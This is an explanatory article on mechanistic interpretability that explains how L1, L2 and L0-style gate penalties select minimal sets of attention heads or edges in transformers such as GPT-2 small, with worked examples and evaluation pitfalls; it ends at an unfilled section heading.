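# Selecting minimal sets of model components with L1 penalties: method and pitfalls in mechanistic interpretability

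## Components, gates and what a minimal set claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Many researchers in the field look for the few parts of a model that a particular task needs. A common method is to attach an adjustable multiplier to every part, then fit the multipliers to preserve the model's answers while penalising their total. Most multipliers fall to zero, and the remaining parts form the selected set. The penalty is called an L1 penalty, after the L1 norm, which is a sum of absolute values. The procedure takes little compute and nearly always returns a set. The conclusions researchers can draw from the set depend on the model's architecture, on what they put in place of the discarded parts, and on the test that the set has passed.

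### The model as a running sum

The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which depends on the token and its position, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a set of neurons that transforms each token's vector separately.

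Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. Write hₗ for the stream as it enters layer l, aₗ for the summed output of that layer's heads and mₗ for the output of its MLP. Then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the residual stream down to the first layer. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. At the top, a final matrix turns this total into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's preferred next token.

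Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to summing a separate term for each head, because the matrix can be cut into one block per head. It therefore makes sense to switch off one head and leave the other heads in the layer running.

Normalisation complicates the simple picture a little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out the pre-layernorm design, in which each attention layer and each MLP receives a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size. This step was traditionally layer normalisation, but most newer models use a variant, RMSNorm. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, up to a variable scaling factor, it merges into the neighbouring weights. That factor matters in a selection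 experiment because removing a component with a large output changes the size of the total, which changes the rescaling for every later component, including those the researcher meant to leave alone. Later components also compute their outputs from the altered stream. As a result, the components' effects on the final answer need not add up, even though their outputs do.

### Components, gates and replacement values

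A component is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to treat as a unit and can switch off separately. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the usual test bed for this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A finer unit is the edge, a connection between two components. Each later component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can keep or remove each output's contribution to that input separately. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. None of these units is obviously the right one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that single neurons and heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond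 to several unrelated things. A head selected for one of its functions may therefore add unrelated functions to the set.

A gate is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a component's output. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) place a gate on each attention head, just before the output matrix, and keep the model's weights frozen. A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, a gate of 0 removes it, and values in between weaken it. The full list of gates is called a mask. Only a binary mask, in which every gate is 0 or 1, specifies a definite set of components, so Conmy and colleagues, in their version of an earlier mask-learning method, round every entry to 0 or 1 after fitting.

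Saying that a component "adds nothing" involves a decision, which the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the field's most common example, helps to show. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Their main measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averages 3.56, and the correct name scores higher 99.3% of the time.

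The simplest way to switch off one head while the model processes that sentence is to replace its output with zero. This removes everything the head would have added, including any constant part that later layers rely on, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name stands in a certain place, but not that one name occurs twice. A third option is to insert the output that the component produces on one matched prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this, citing an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both push the network into states too far from those that actual inputs produce.

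A gate can serve all three. If a is the component's normal output, r the replacement value and g the gate, the component passes on

g·a + (1 − g)·r

which reduces to plain multiplication when r is zero. The choice of r changes which components look important. A head whose only contribution is a constant offset will seem essential when the replacement is zero and idle when it is the average. Sets chosen under one rule may also fail under another: according to Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, sets that researchers found with averages or other-prompt values in the background typically stop working when zeros take their place, because much of the original information had survived in the background.

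### Why the search has to be joint

A set of n components has 2ⁿ possible subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have roughly 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and the number of subsets of its edges has more than 9,600 digits, so trying every subset is infeasible in both cases. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated candidate sets exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, but they had to use toy networks, one of them with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

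Switching off one head at a time takes only 144 tests, but the results can mislead because a head's effect can depend on which other heads are running. IOI is the standard example. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads in seven groups, including three "Name Mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When they knocked out all three at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues named the eight with the most direct influence on the output after the knockout "Backup Name Movers". Ranking heads only by how much their removal hurts performance would have put the Name Movers near the bottom.

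The same paper illustrates the general problem with a small example in which a model has two identical routes, either of which produces the right answer. Removing either route alone does no harm, so tests on single components score both at zero. Deleting both on the basis of those scores would destroy the behaviour.

One remedy is to delete components cumulatively, testing each one in the model that remains after the earlier deletions. The ACDC algorithm does this with edges. It would cut one route and keep the other, but which one it keeps depends on the order in which it visits them. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, report one case in which the order affected their results.

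Gates offer a different remedy. Once a component can be half open, the model's error on the task changes smoothly as its gate moves, and a single backward pass through the network (the calculation that ordinary training uses) gives the slope of the error with respect to every gate at once. Gradient descent then moves all the gates a small step together and repeats. The quantity it lowers is, in outline,

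task error + λ × (sum of the gates)

where λ, the penalty strength, is the price of keeping a gate open. Without some such price there would be little reason for a useless gate to close. Nam and colleagues need only one adjustable number per head, and fit them in minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

A joint search does better on the two-route model than single tests, which find neither route, but it tends to find only one of the two. As the gates on one route close, the error depends more on the other route, so that route's gates stay open. Keeping both routes open would increase the penalty without improving accuracy, so the search tends to drop one. The same thing happens in real models. Méloux and colleagues found different sets that pass the same test in toy networks, and Chen and colleagues found them in GPT-2. Barez and colleagues judge that methods of this kind usually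 find smaller sets than the alternatives, but that they are somewhat random and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

A set of components is minimal if removing any one of them makes the set fail the chosen test. Other sets may also pass, and some of them may be smaller.

### Two uses of the L1 penalty

Interpretability researchers also use the L1 penalty in a second way, which looks similar on paper. They run the unmodified model on many prompts and record the activations, that is, the numbers that its neurons or heads produce. Each prompt has a label y, perhaps a grammatical property of the sentence. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to the labels:

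y ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, with a penalty of λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Sparse regression sets most weights to zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights form the selected set. Using a fitted predictor to select components is older than most work on circuits. Barez and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Dalvi and colleagues that selects individual neurons from the weights of a classifier.

Both procedures produce a short list of components, and a published figure may not make clear which one was used. A gate changes the model's computation, and its fit depends on how the model's output responds. A regression weight belongs to a separate predictor, so fitting it leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

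### Four claims about a selected set

Papers often call a selected set a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections among them that is supposed to carry out the task. "Carry out" can mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that the set predicts the behaviour, meaning that someone who knows the activations of these components can tell what the model will do or which property the input has. The right test of this claim is accuracy on prompts not used in fitting. Sparse regression alone cannot support a stronger claim because, as Nam and colleagues explain, the model may not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. In IOI, for example, a head's output could reveal which name occurs twice even if no later layer depends on it.

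A second claim is that the set suffices. Here one keeps the set running, gives every other component its replacement value, and compares the result with the full model. Barez and colleagues write the score as a ratio:

sufficiency = (task score with only the set active) ÷ (task score of the full model)

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identify reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues compare the complete output distributions using the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and Méloux and colleagues count the inputs on which the answers disagree. All of these measure output match, and a plain gate search optimises only for output match and small size.

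To claim that the set is necessary, one needs the opposite experiment: replace the set and leave the rest of the model running.

necessity = 1 − (task score without the set) ÷ (task score of the full model)

Chen and colleagues removed a set of 1,158 edges that performs IOI perfectly by itself, and accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against the removal of random sets of the same size, since removing enough of any network breaks it. Necessity also doesn't show that a component is specific to the task. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP in GPT-2 small was the only MLP whose individual removal seriously hurt IOI, but many other tasks may well need it too.

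A component can easily be sufficient without being necessary. In the two-route model, either route suffices alone, so neither is necessary. Barez and colleagues remark that in practice a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once. Wang and colleagues also use "minimality" in an unusual sense, requiring only that, for each head in the circuit, there is some combination of other removals after which losing that head matters. Under that criterion, a circuit can include both routes of the two-route model, and Backup Name Movers belong in the circuit. Under the usual definition, one of the two routes would have to be removed.

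The strongest claim is that the set is the mechanism the model uses. This requires that the parts do in isolation what they do in the full model. The word "faithful" is best reserved for circuits that meet this requirement, although many papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, use "faithfulness" to mean that the circuit's output matches the model's. Evidence for the strongest claim has to concern the model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. A mask doesn't describe what the parts do, so there is nothing yet to validate. Wang and colleagues did offer a description, which was that the Name Mover heads copy names. They checked it by simulating what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared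 with under 20% for an average head. Another test is to swap a component's activation for its value on a different prompt and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

One can also knock out the same components in the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still agree. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, and it matched the full model's output about as well as their own circuit did. When they knocked out whole groups of heads, however, the full model kept working and the smaller circuit failed. Their own circuit passed this test, but a search for the knockouts that caused the most disagreement found gaps between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

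## How an L1 penalty drives a gate to zero

A gate search minimizes the task error plus λ times the sum of the gates. Closing a gate slightly usually raises the error and always lowers the penalty, so where the gate ends up depends on which changes faster. A single gate with a simple error curve shows why some gates stop at exactly zero and why those that stay open end up below 1.

### One gate

Suppose the search measures error as the distance between the gated model's answer and the full model's answer. With the gate g at 1, the two models are identical and the error is zero. As the gate closes, the error grows slowly at first and then faster. The simplest curve of this kind is

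task error = ½a(1 − g)²

In this section, a is a positive number that measures how much the task depends on the component. It no longer stands for the component's output. Closing the gate completely adds ½a to the error. For example, suppose the component adds c to the score of the right answer, and the error is half the square of the change in that score. Then a = c², so doubling the component's effect quadruples a.

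The quadratic fits a real error curve well near g = 1 if the curve has its minimum there, but further away the curve can have any shape. If the search measures error by the score of the right answer instead of agreement with the full model, the minimum may not be at 1, since some heads lower that score. The value of a also depends on the other gates. When two components can replace each other, a may be close to zero for both until one of their gates closes.

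The L1 penalty adds λ|g|, which equals λg because a gate is never negative:

total = ½a(1 − g)² + λg

The slope of this total is λ − a(1 − g). It is zero at g = 1 − λ/a, and that is the best gate as long as the number isn't negative. If λ is larger than a, the total rises all the way from g = 0 to g = 1, so the best gate is 0. One formula covers both cases:

best gate = max(0, 1 − λ/a)

With λ = 0.1, a component with a = 0.5 gets a gate of 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, and one with a = 0.12 gets 1 − 0.1/0.12, or about 0.17. For a component with a = 0.05, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1. Gates can't be negative, so its gate is 0.

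Closing a gate reduces the penalty at the rate λ, whatever the gate's current value. It increases the error at the rate a(1 − g), which is zero for a fully open gate and grows to a as the gate closes. For the weakest component, this rate never exceeds 0.05, which is half of λ, so the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the gate is fully closed. The same holds for any a below λ, such as 0.03 or 0.09, so raising λ widens the range of components whose gates end at exactly zero.

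### Why a squared penalty does not select

An L2 penalty charges for the square of the gate. With ½λg² in place of λg, the saving from closing a gate a little further is λg, which shrinks as the gate closes. The best gate is where λg = a(1 − g), so

best gate = a / (a + λ)

With the L2 penalty, the same three components get gates of 0.83, 0.55 and 0.33. Even a component with a = 0.001 gets a gate of about 0.01. Near zero the L2 penalty is almost flat, while the error is at its steepest, so the gate stays slightly open for any component that affects the task at all. A researcher could still impose a cut-off afterwards, but the penalty would not provide a natural value for it.

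An L1 penalty produces exact zeros only if the software's update rule allows them. When gradient descent adjusts the gate directly, the program has to clip the gate to the range from 0 to 1 after every step. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the gate of an idle component (a = 0) then falls from 1 to 0 in ten steps, and clipping keeps it there. Regression weights can be negative, so plain gradient descent keeps pushing a useless weight back and forth across zero. Software for sparse regression usually avoids this by moving each weight towards zero by a fixed amount and setting it to zero if it would otherwise change sign.

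### Survivors shrink

The component with a = 0.5 matters to the task, but the penalty lowers its gate to 0.8, an effect called shrinkage. At 0.8, opening the gate further would reduce the error at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same rate at which the penalty would grow. The gate falls short of 1 by λ/a, so the gates of weaker components shrink more. Doubling λ to 0.2 lowers this gate to 0.6 without any change in the model or the task, so a gate of 0.8 doesn't mean that the task uses 80% of the component.

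An L1 penalty also drives small weights to zero in sparse regression, with slightly different arithmetic. If the activations are uncorrelated and have a standard scale, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, unpenalised weights of 0.5, 0.12 and 0.05 become 0.4, 0.02 and 0. Statisticians often use the penalty only to choose the variables, then refit the model with those variables and no penalty.

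For gates, the equivalent of refitting is to set each one to 0 or 1 and run the model again. This step is necessary because only a binary mask specifies a set of components, and its error can differ from that of the fitted mask. If the errors of the three example components add up, the total task error is about 0.077 at their fitted gates of 0.8, 0.17 and 0. Setting both nonzero gates to 1 lowers the error to 0.025. Rounding at 0.5 instead removes the middle component and raises the error to 0.085.

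In a real model, fully opening the surviving gates may even make performance worse. Their components' outputs all grow at once, which changes the rescaling before every later component. Some gates may also have settled at intermediate values because, with other components removed, full strength pushed the answer too far. Whether performance gets worse can only be determined by measuring it with the binary mask.

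### L0: a fixed price per component

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every gate that isn't zero, whatever its size. A gate of 0.1 adds as much as a gate of 1, so there is no reason to leave a useful component partly open. Keeping a component fully open adds λ to the loss and deleting it adds ½a in error, so keeping it is better when ½a is greater than λ.

| a | Error if deleted (½a) | Gate under L1 | Gate under L2 | Gate under L0 |
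|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

All three penalties in the table use λ = 0.1, but L1 keeps the middle component and L0 removes it. L1 keeps any component with a above λ, while L0 keeps only those with a above 2λ. A value of λ from a paper that uses one penalty therefore doesn't carry over to the other. Rounding the L1 gates at 0.5 gives the same selection as L0 here, since 1 − λ/a exceeds ½ exactly when ½a exceeds λ. That match depends on the quadratic curve and on having one gate at a time, so it isn't a safe assumption for a real model.

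An L0 penalty matches the goal of finding a small set more closely than an L1 penalty does. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) points out that the Akaike and Schwarz criteria, two standard ways to choose between statistical models, are L0 penalties with particular values of λ. It also shows the penalties between L1 and L0, which are proportional to |g| raised to a power between 0 and 1. These shrink large values less as the power falls, and the shrinkage disappears when the power reaches zero.

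Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave the same reason for preferring L0 in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, where they put gates on the attention heads of a translation model. They wanted to disable the less important heads completely rather than just reduce their outputs.

Gradient descent can't use L0 directly. The penalty is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its slope never shows which way to move a gate. Without a useful slope, the search again requires comparing 2ⁿ subsets. Most of the gates researchers use are designed to get around this problem.

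### The sigmoid gate

The simplest way to keep a gate between 0 and 1 without clipping is to compute it from an unrestricted number α:

g = σ(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

Gradient descent adjusts α, often called the logit of the gate. At α = 0 the gate is half open, and at α = 5 it is 0.993. By the chain rule, the slope of the total with respect to α is

(λ − a(1 − g)) × g(1 − g)

The first factor is the slope from the one-gate example. The second comes from the sigmoid and multiplies both the penalty's contribution and the task's, so the two still balance when the strong component's gate is at 0.8.

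The speed changes a great deal, though, because the factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 at α = 0 but only about 0.0066 at α = 5, nearly 40 times smaller. A search that starts close to the intact model, with every gate almost open, therefore starts slowly. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the idle component's gate closed in ten steps when trained directly. As a sigmoid gate starting at α = 5, it needs about 1,600 steps of plain gradient descent to fall to 0.5, about 1,600 more to reach 0.007, and another 8,500 to reach 0.001. It never reaches zero, because σ(α) is positive for every finite α.

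After a short run, a gate still at 0.99 may therefore belong to an essential component or to an idle one whose α has barely moved. Running the search for longer, or checking whether the gate is still falling when the run ends, can distinguish the two. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which makes up for much of the slow start. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would take the idle gate from α = 5 to α = 0 in roughly 500 steps. Like plain gradient descent, it can't bring the gate to exactly zero, so a sigmoid search always needs a cut-off.

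The "L1" term of Nam and colleagues applies to α, the inverse sigmoid of the gate, rather than to the gate itself. The penalty's gradient with respect to α is therefore the same size everywhere, so an idle gate doesn't get stuck near 1. Without a limit, α could keep falling and lower the penalty forever, so they clip the term. The formula 1 − λ/a doesn't apply to their gates. Their λ also has the opposite sign, so a positive value pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them closed.

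### Gates that open at random

Another reading of a gate value leads back to L0. Instead of running a component at 30% strength, the search can open it fully in 30% of training passes and close it fully in the rest. Write p for the probability that a gate is open. The expected number of open gates is then the sum of the probabilities:

expected L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This sum is differentiable, so gradient descent can lower it. It is also an L1 penalty on the probabilities, because probabilities are never negative. Louizos and colleagues start from this sum in their method.

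It might seem that an L1 penalty on probabilities would shrink them, as it shrinks gates. In the one-gate example it doesn't. The component is either fully open, with no error, or fully closed, with an error of ½a. The average error is ½a(1 − p), which is a straight line in p, and the expected total is

½a + p(λ − ½a)

A straight line has its lowest point at one end. The best p is therefore 1 if ½a is greater than λ and 0 if it is smaller, which is the L0 rule. For the strong component, the slope is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so p rises to 1, whereas the ordinary L1 gate stopped at 0.8.

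With many independent gates, the average error is still linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, whatever the shape of the error curve. So at least one best solution has every probability at 0 or 1, although gradient descent may settle on a worse solution.

A penalty's name doesn't reliably show whether it shrinks the gates of the components it keeps. In Chen and colleagues' method, σ(α) is the probability that an edge is open, and the model runs with each edge either on or off. Their penalty is the average of σ(α) over all edges, so it approximates L0 even though it looks like an L1 penalty on sigmoid gates. In any published search, shrinkage depends on what multiplies the component's output during fitting. It applies if the multiplier is σ(α) itself, whereas with a random draw of 0 or 1 the penalty approximates L0.

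Random gates are hard to train with backpropagation. The expected penalty has a slope, but the error depends on a draw that jumps between 0 and 1, and backpropagation can't pass a useful slope through a jump. Some statistical estimators don't need that slope, but Louizos and colleagues reject the standard one because its estimates vary too much from draw to draw. Two kinds of gate are commonly used to solve this problem.

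### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues replaced the on/off draw with one that can land on 0, on 1 or in between. The program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + α) / β)

Here α is the number that gradient descent adjusts (they write it as log α), and β is a temperature. A low β pushes s towards the two ends. Since s itself never quite reaches 0 or 1, the program stretches it over a slightly wider interval, from γ to ζ, and clips whatever falls outside:

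s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

g = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Louizos and colleagues used γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3 in all their experiments. With those settings, any s below about 0.083 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above about 0.917 gives a gate of exactly 1. If α = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and clips to 0, while u = 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5 and u = 0.9 gives a gate of 1.

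The penalty is λ times the sum of the probabilities that the gates are non-zero. For one gate, that probability is

P(g ≠ 0) = σ(α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With the settings above, the probability that the gate is non-zero is approximately σ(α + 1.6). At α = 0, this is 0.83. The gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%. Lowering α to −4 reduces the probability to 0.08. The penalty depends only on how often the gate is non-zero, not on how far it is open, so it doesn't directly push a useful component's gate toward smaller non-zero values.

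Training depends on the draws that fall between 0 and 1, because a small change in α changes the gate only there. Draws that clip to 0 or 1 contribute no gradient from the task loss. At α = −4, only about 8% of draws fall between 0 and 1, so a gate that has closed by mistake has few chances to reopen. The penalty also still closes an open gate slowly at first. At α = 5, its gradient is 0.0014λ, even smaller than for the plain sigmoid gate.

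After training, Louizos and colleagues replace the random gate with a fixed one:

ĝ = min(1, max(0, σ(α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

The fixed gate is exactly zero once α falls below −2.4. The fixed gate and the random gate can give different counts of the remaining components. When the fixed gate reaches zero, the random gate is still non-zero in 31% of draws. For gates that are mostly open, the mismatch is reversed. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) gives the example of a weight that is zero in 10% of training draws but non-zero in the final network. Under the settings above, its fixed gate would be 0.67.

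When Gale and colleagues tried to reproduce an image-classification result from Louizos and colleagues, their network was about as sparse as the original during training, but none of its final weights were zero. On ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, hundreds of runs either kept full accuracy and removed nothing, or removed weights and did no better than guessing. The same method worked well on a translation transformer at low and moderate sparsity. Gale and colleagues gated individual weights while training them, which is harder than gating a few hundred components of a frozen model. Still, their results are a good reason to count the components in the final mask rather than rely on the expected count from training.

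Voita and colleagues had less trouble gating whole heads. Nearly all their gates ended almost completely open or closed, although the penalty only rewards closing. They attributed this to the noise, which discourages middle values. They could then set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, and use the result as an ordinary transformer. On one dataset, 10 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that reads the source sentence were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. On film subtitles, keeping only four of these heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. However, they kept training that part of the model while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the others. The experiment therefore measures how few heads a translation model can work with, not which heads the original model used.

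### The Gumbel-sigmoid gate

The other common gate is strictly on or off whenever the model runs. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use it in DiscoGP, a method that can gate a model's edges, its individual weights, or both. The program draws two uniform random numbers, U₁ and U₂, and computes

s = σ((α − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where τ is a temperature. The noise has the same distribution as log u − log(1 − u) in the hard concrete formula, so up to this point the two gates are close relatives. Instead of stretching and clipping s, the program rounds it: the gate is 1 if s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is σ(α), whatever the temperature. The average of σ(α) over all gates, which Yu and colleagues use as their penalty, is therefore exactly the expected fraction of open gates. Because they average and don't sum, the price of one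 edge is λ divided by the number of edges. With GPT-2 small's 32,000 or so edges, a λ of 1 would amount to about 0.00003 per edge.

Rounding creates a jump, so the method needs a trick known as a straight-through gradient. The forward pass uses the rounded gate, while the backward pass uses the slope of the unrounded s. In code, this takes one line:

g = (rounded s − s) + s

with an instruction to treat the bracket as a constant when computing slopes. The value of g is the rounded one, but its slope is that of s.

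The advantage is that every training pass runs a definite set of components, so fitting and testing use the same kind of mask and no half-open gates need rounding at the end. Yu and colleagues report that, with a mask on edges alone, GPT-2 small kept about 3% of its edges and predicted the right name in every IOI test sentence, with the removed edges set to zero.

The drawback is bias, an objection Louizos and colleagues raise against straight-through gradients in general. In the one-gate example, opening the gate from 0 to 1 reduces the error by ½a, but the straight-through gradient uses the slope of the error curve at the drawn value, which has magnitude a when the gate is closed and zero when it is open. No single draw gives the right answer, and the average over many draws is only approximately right. A lower temperature brings the average closer but makes individual gradients more erratic.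 The method often works well in practice, but a gate's final position depends partly on this approximation, and comparing runs with different temperatures or seeds is an easy way to see how much.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

Much of the direct evidence on shrinkage comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The standard version had an L1 penalty on the strength of each feature. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which a feature of true strength 1 comes out at ½ when λ = 1, and they found that shrinkage in trained SAEs grew with λ. Another test keeps the chosen features but refits their strengths without the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this tended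 to raise strengths in SAEs trained with L1, but not in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model. Strengths rose by 22.5% under L1 and hardly moved under TopK, and refitting closed 91% of the L1 version's reconstruction gap. On a small language model, however, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting the strengths gave only a small part of the improvement from their own design, which applies L1 only to the decision whether a feature is on. They suggested that the rest came from learning better features, which would mean that L1 had also made the features themselves worse, and rescaling could not fix that. The field has since moved towards penalties on the number of active features. Google's Gemma Scope 2, described by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope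 2*, covers all layers of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their training combined a quadratic L0 penalty with a second penalty that prevents features from being active too often.

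## Running a gate search: objective, replacement value and penalty strength

To run a gate search, a researcher must decide which parts of the model get gates, which prompts to use, what counts as error and what a component outputs when its gate is closed. The researcher must also choose the gates' starting values, the penalty strength, the threshold for rounding the fitted gates to 0 or 1, and how to re-test the result. Published searches differ on almost all of these choices, and any of them can change which components are kept.

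### Units, prompts and replacement values

Attention heads are the easiest unit to gate. Even a large model has only a few thousand, so the fit is quick and a person can inspect every selected head. But selecting a head also selects all its connections, including those the task doesn't use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, counts a selected head or MLP as all of its outgoing edges. On that count, circuits of whole heads and MLPs did much worse than circuits of edges. Edge gates give finer sets but need more memory, because the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of only their sum.

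The model has to be able to do the task on the chosen prompts. On MIB's tasks, GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in searching it for a multiple-choice circuit. The prompts also need variety, because a set of components that works for one sentence pattern may fail on another, and a search on a single template can't detect that failure.

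If the replacement values come from another prompt, every prompt needs a partner, and the choice of partner changes the task. In an example Mueller and colleagues give from IOI, the partner sentence swaps one name for a random one. The search then looks for components that favour the correct name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the correct name. Replacement leaves whatever the two prompts share unchanged, so components that handle only the shared part appear inactive.

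Mueller and colleagues also compared replacement values while keeping the selection method the same. For IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with values from a partner prompt were at a distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. Averages gave 0.28, and constants fitted to do as little damage as possible gave 0.29. For IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the three results lay between 0.15 and 0.19. However, the final test always used partner prompts, which favoured searches that had done the same. It is safest to search with the replacement value that the later test or application will use. Zero is the natural choice for someone who plans to delete the heads permanently.

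### What the objective rewards

One common objective is to match the full model's output distribution, usually by lowering the KL divergence between the gated model's outputs and the full model's. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two agree, so a set of components gains nothing by doing the task better than the full model. The other common objective is to maximise the score of the right answer, or its lead over a wrong one. That lead has no upper limit, so a set can score higher than the full model.

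In IOI, for example, some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. Suppose the helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 1.44, which leaves the model's average of 3.56. An objective that rewards matching the model favours keeping both groups. A search that maximises the logit difference instead closes the gates on the harmful heads and reaches 5, or 140% of the full model's score, with fewer components. The resulting circuit looks excellent on a chart of size against score, but it leaves out part of what the model does on every prompt.

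Mueller and colleagues consider both objectives legitimate. Maximising the answer suits a researcher who wants the components that help with a task, while matching suits one who wants the whole algorithm, including the parts that hinder the task. They criticise the many studies that select components for one purpose and score them for the other.

A circuit can also do well on an answer-based score through a shortcut. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a number above 43. The usual score is the probability of all later years minus the probability of all earlier ones. They point out that a circuit that always predicts 99 would do well on this score without comparing years, so they added a second score that counts only the ten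 years on either side of 43.

The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a component that only affects punctuation or the choice between unrelated words still reduces the error, and the search may keep it. Restricting the comparison to the possible answers avoids this but ignores anything else the circuit gets wrong.

### Starting gates, penalty strength and cut-off

Most searches start with every gate nearly open, so the first gradients are computed on a nearly intact model. Starting the gates at one half avoids the slow phase of sigmoid gates, but the first gradients are then computed on a network with every component at half strength, which may have little in common with the intact model.

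There is no standard value of λ because its scale depends on the units of the objective. If the error is a KL divergence, λ is the amount by which a fully open gate must reduce the divergence to justify its penalty. If the error is a logit difference, λ is measured in logits. The scale also depends on whether the penalty sums or averages the gates. Researchers therefore usually sweep λ. They fit the gates at a series of values, perhaps from 0.001 to 1 with each about three times the last, and record the size and score of the binary mask at each one.

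Every value of λ needs a new fit. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained masks at many sizes with two older methods, one using an L1 penalty and the other an L0 penalty. These sweeps took about 50 times as much compute as one run of their own method. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid the sweep by fixing the mask size in advance, and Arora and colleagues avoid it by learning a ranking of all the components.

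The usual cut-off is 0.5. Counting the fitted gates between 0.2 and 0.8 shows how much this choice matters. If only a few fall in that range, almost any cut-off gives the same set. If many do, the size of the set depends mostly on the cut-off, and a longer run or a different kind of gate may help.

The final mask should be scored on prompts that were not used to fit the gates or to choose λ and the cut-off. The best of ten noisy scores is too high on average, even if all ten candidates are equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work tested circuits on the same examples used to find them. For the 30-template version of IOI, they used 200 prompts to fit the gates, 200 for validation and 36,084 for the final test. MIB has a private IOI test set with names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

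### Filter heads in Llama-70B

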